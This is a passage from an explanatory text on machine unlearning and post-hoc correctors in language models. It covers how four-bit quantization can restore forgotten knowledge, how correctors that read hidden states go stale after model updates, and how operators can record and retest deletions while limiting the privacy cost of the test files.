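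Companies often compress a finished model by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a few values. In the version that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, describe, a weight $w$ in a group becomes

$$Q(w) = \Delta\cdot\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where $N$ is the number of bits and the maximum is taken over the group. If the largest weight is 0.8 and $N = 4$, the step $\Delta$ is 0.1. A weight of 0.230 becomes 0.2, and so does 0.231. If unlearning moves every weight by 0.001, only about one in a hundred crosses a rounding boundary, and the others end up exactly where they would have been without unlearning.

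Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods that also try to preserve the model's usefulness. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they should have forgotten, and 83% after compression to four bits. Such methods change the weights very little. Common benchmarks use learning rates of at most 0.00001, while Llama 3 8B was originally trained with a peak rate of 0.0003. Zhang and colleagues therefore raised the learning rate and changed only the parts of the network most involved in the forgotten data. This helped, but the results depended heavily on the settings.

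Two 2026 papers support this explanation. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that more than 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same value with and without unlearning, and proposes a training method that makes the change in the model's outputs large enough to survive rounding. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, calculated that preserving performance on retained data limits the typical change in an eight-billion-parameter model to about 1/380 of the smallest rounding step. In their experiments, compression partly reversed the effect of methods that achieved real forgetting, and the methods whose results survived had hardly changed the model.

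The paper's own method, MANSU, changes about 3% of the weights and makes each change at least one full rounding step in size. After compression, accuracy on dangerous biology questions fell by a further four percentage points, and general knowledge accuracy stayed within three points of the original model's.

The amount of recovery varies widely. Among the other methods that Sadhu and colleagues tested, the largest recovery was only about five to seven points of accuracy (their abstract and introduction give different figures), and some methods showed little or no recovery. When Dorna and colleagues rounded unlearned models to four bits, extraction strength and the truth ratio barely changed. The 83% is therefore not a general recovery rate, but it is high enough that a company should test the compressed model it serves. Xu and colleagues point out that the comparison model must be compressed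 in the same way, because compression itself changes a model's answers.

### How correctors go out of date

A corrector learns from past errors, which can stop being representative of new ones even if the model doesn't change. Suppose it catches 90% of wrong birthplaces and 30% of wrong dates. If nine out of ten errors are birthplaces, it catches 84% overall. If users start asking more about dates and the two kinds of error become equally common, it catches only 60%. A stored correction can also become wrong. Amsel's birthplace won't change, but a company's chief executive eventually will.

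Updates to the main model are a bigger problem for correctors that read its hidden states. Suppose a linear rule rejects an answer when $2z_1 + z_2 \ge 10$:

| Case | Before the update | Score | After the update | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known error | (4, 3) | 11 | (3.4, 2.8) | 9.6 |
| Good answer | (4, 1.5) | 9.5 | (4.3, 1.6) | 10.2 |

The same rule now allows the error and blocks the good answer. Any change to the weights, including compression or a round of unlearning, can cause such a shift, so deleting one person's data could disable another person's correction. The keys in a memory such as GRACE have the same weakness, but SERAC avoids it by comparing texts.

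Corrections can also conflict, as they do with linear rules and in GRACE, so an operator has to retest the earlier ones after adding a new one.

There is much less evidence about this upkeep than about building correctors. In the experiments described earlier, the correctors that read hidden states ran on the model version they were built for, so the results don't show how quickly these correctors deteriorate after an update or how often an operator should rebuild them.

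### Records and repeat tests

An operator needs the original questions to rebuild a corrector, because hidden states saved from an old model are useless for a new one. The correction record should also contain the wrong answer, the right answer with its source and date, the model version, and a sample of good answers to check for false alarms. For a deletion, the operator should record what the request covered, where copies went, which versions were tested, and which tests were not run.

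Xu and colleagues recommend retesting deletions after later requests, fine-tuning, the merging of models and the rebuilding of an index. If correctors are included, the list might look like this:

| Change | Test for deletions | Test for correctors |
|---|---|---|
| Another round of deletions | Earlier deletions and retained answers | Known errors and good answers |
| Fine-tuning, a new model or compression | The same, on the model that users will get | Rebuild the rules from the stored questions, then test as above |
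| Rebuilt index, restored backup or reconnected server | Search for the page, its copies and summaries, with and without the cache | Check that the latest corrections are in place |
| New correction | Check that it doesn't store deleted data | Look for conflicts with earlier corrections |
| No known change | A sample of old deletions at regular intervals | A newly labelled sample of recent outputs |

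If an operator makes ten deletions per round and tests all current and earlier ones each time, the total reaches 50,500 checks after 100 rounds, compared with 1,000 if the operator tests each deletion once. Sampling requires far fewer checks. If 5% of 1,000 old deletions have failed, a random sample of 60 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But a sample can miss a particular person's failed deletion, so the operator should retest the most harmful items every time. Checking correctors takes more human work. If 1% of the accepted answers are wrong, someone has to label about 10,000 answers to find 100 errors that the corrector missed.

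The tests also create a privacy problem, because the company has to keep a file linking Ruth Amsel to Lisbon to check that the assistant no longer makes that link. Xu and colleagues warn that a history of where data went can preserve the data itself. A digital fingerprint of the news page can stop an exact copy from entering the next training dataset, but nobody can write test questions from a fingerprint. The company therefore has to restrict access to the test file, tell Amsel that it exists and decide when to delete it.
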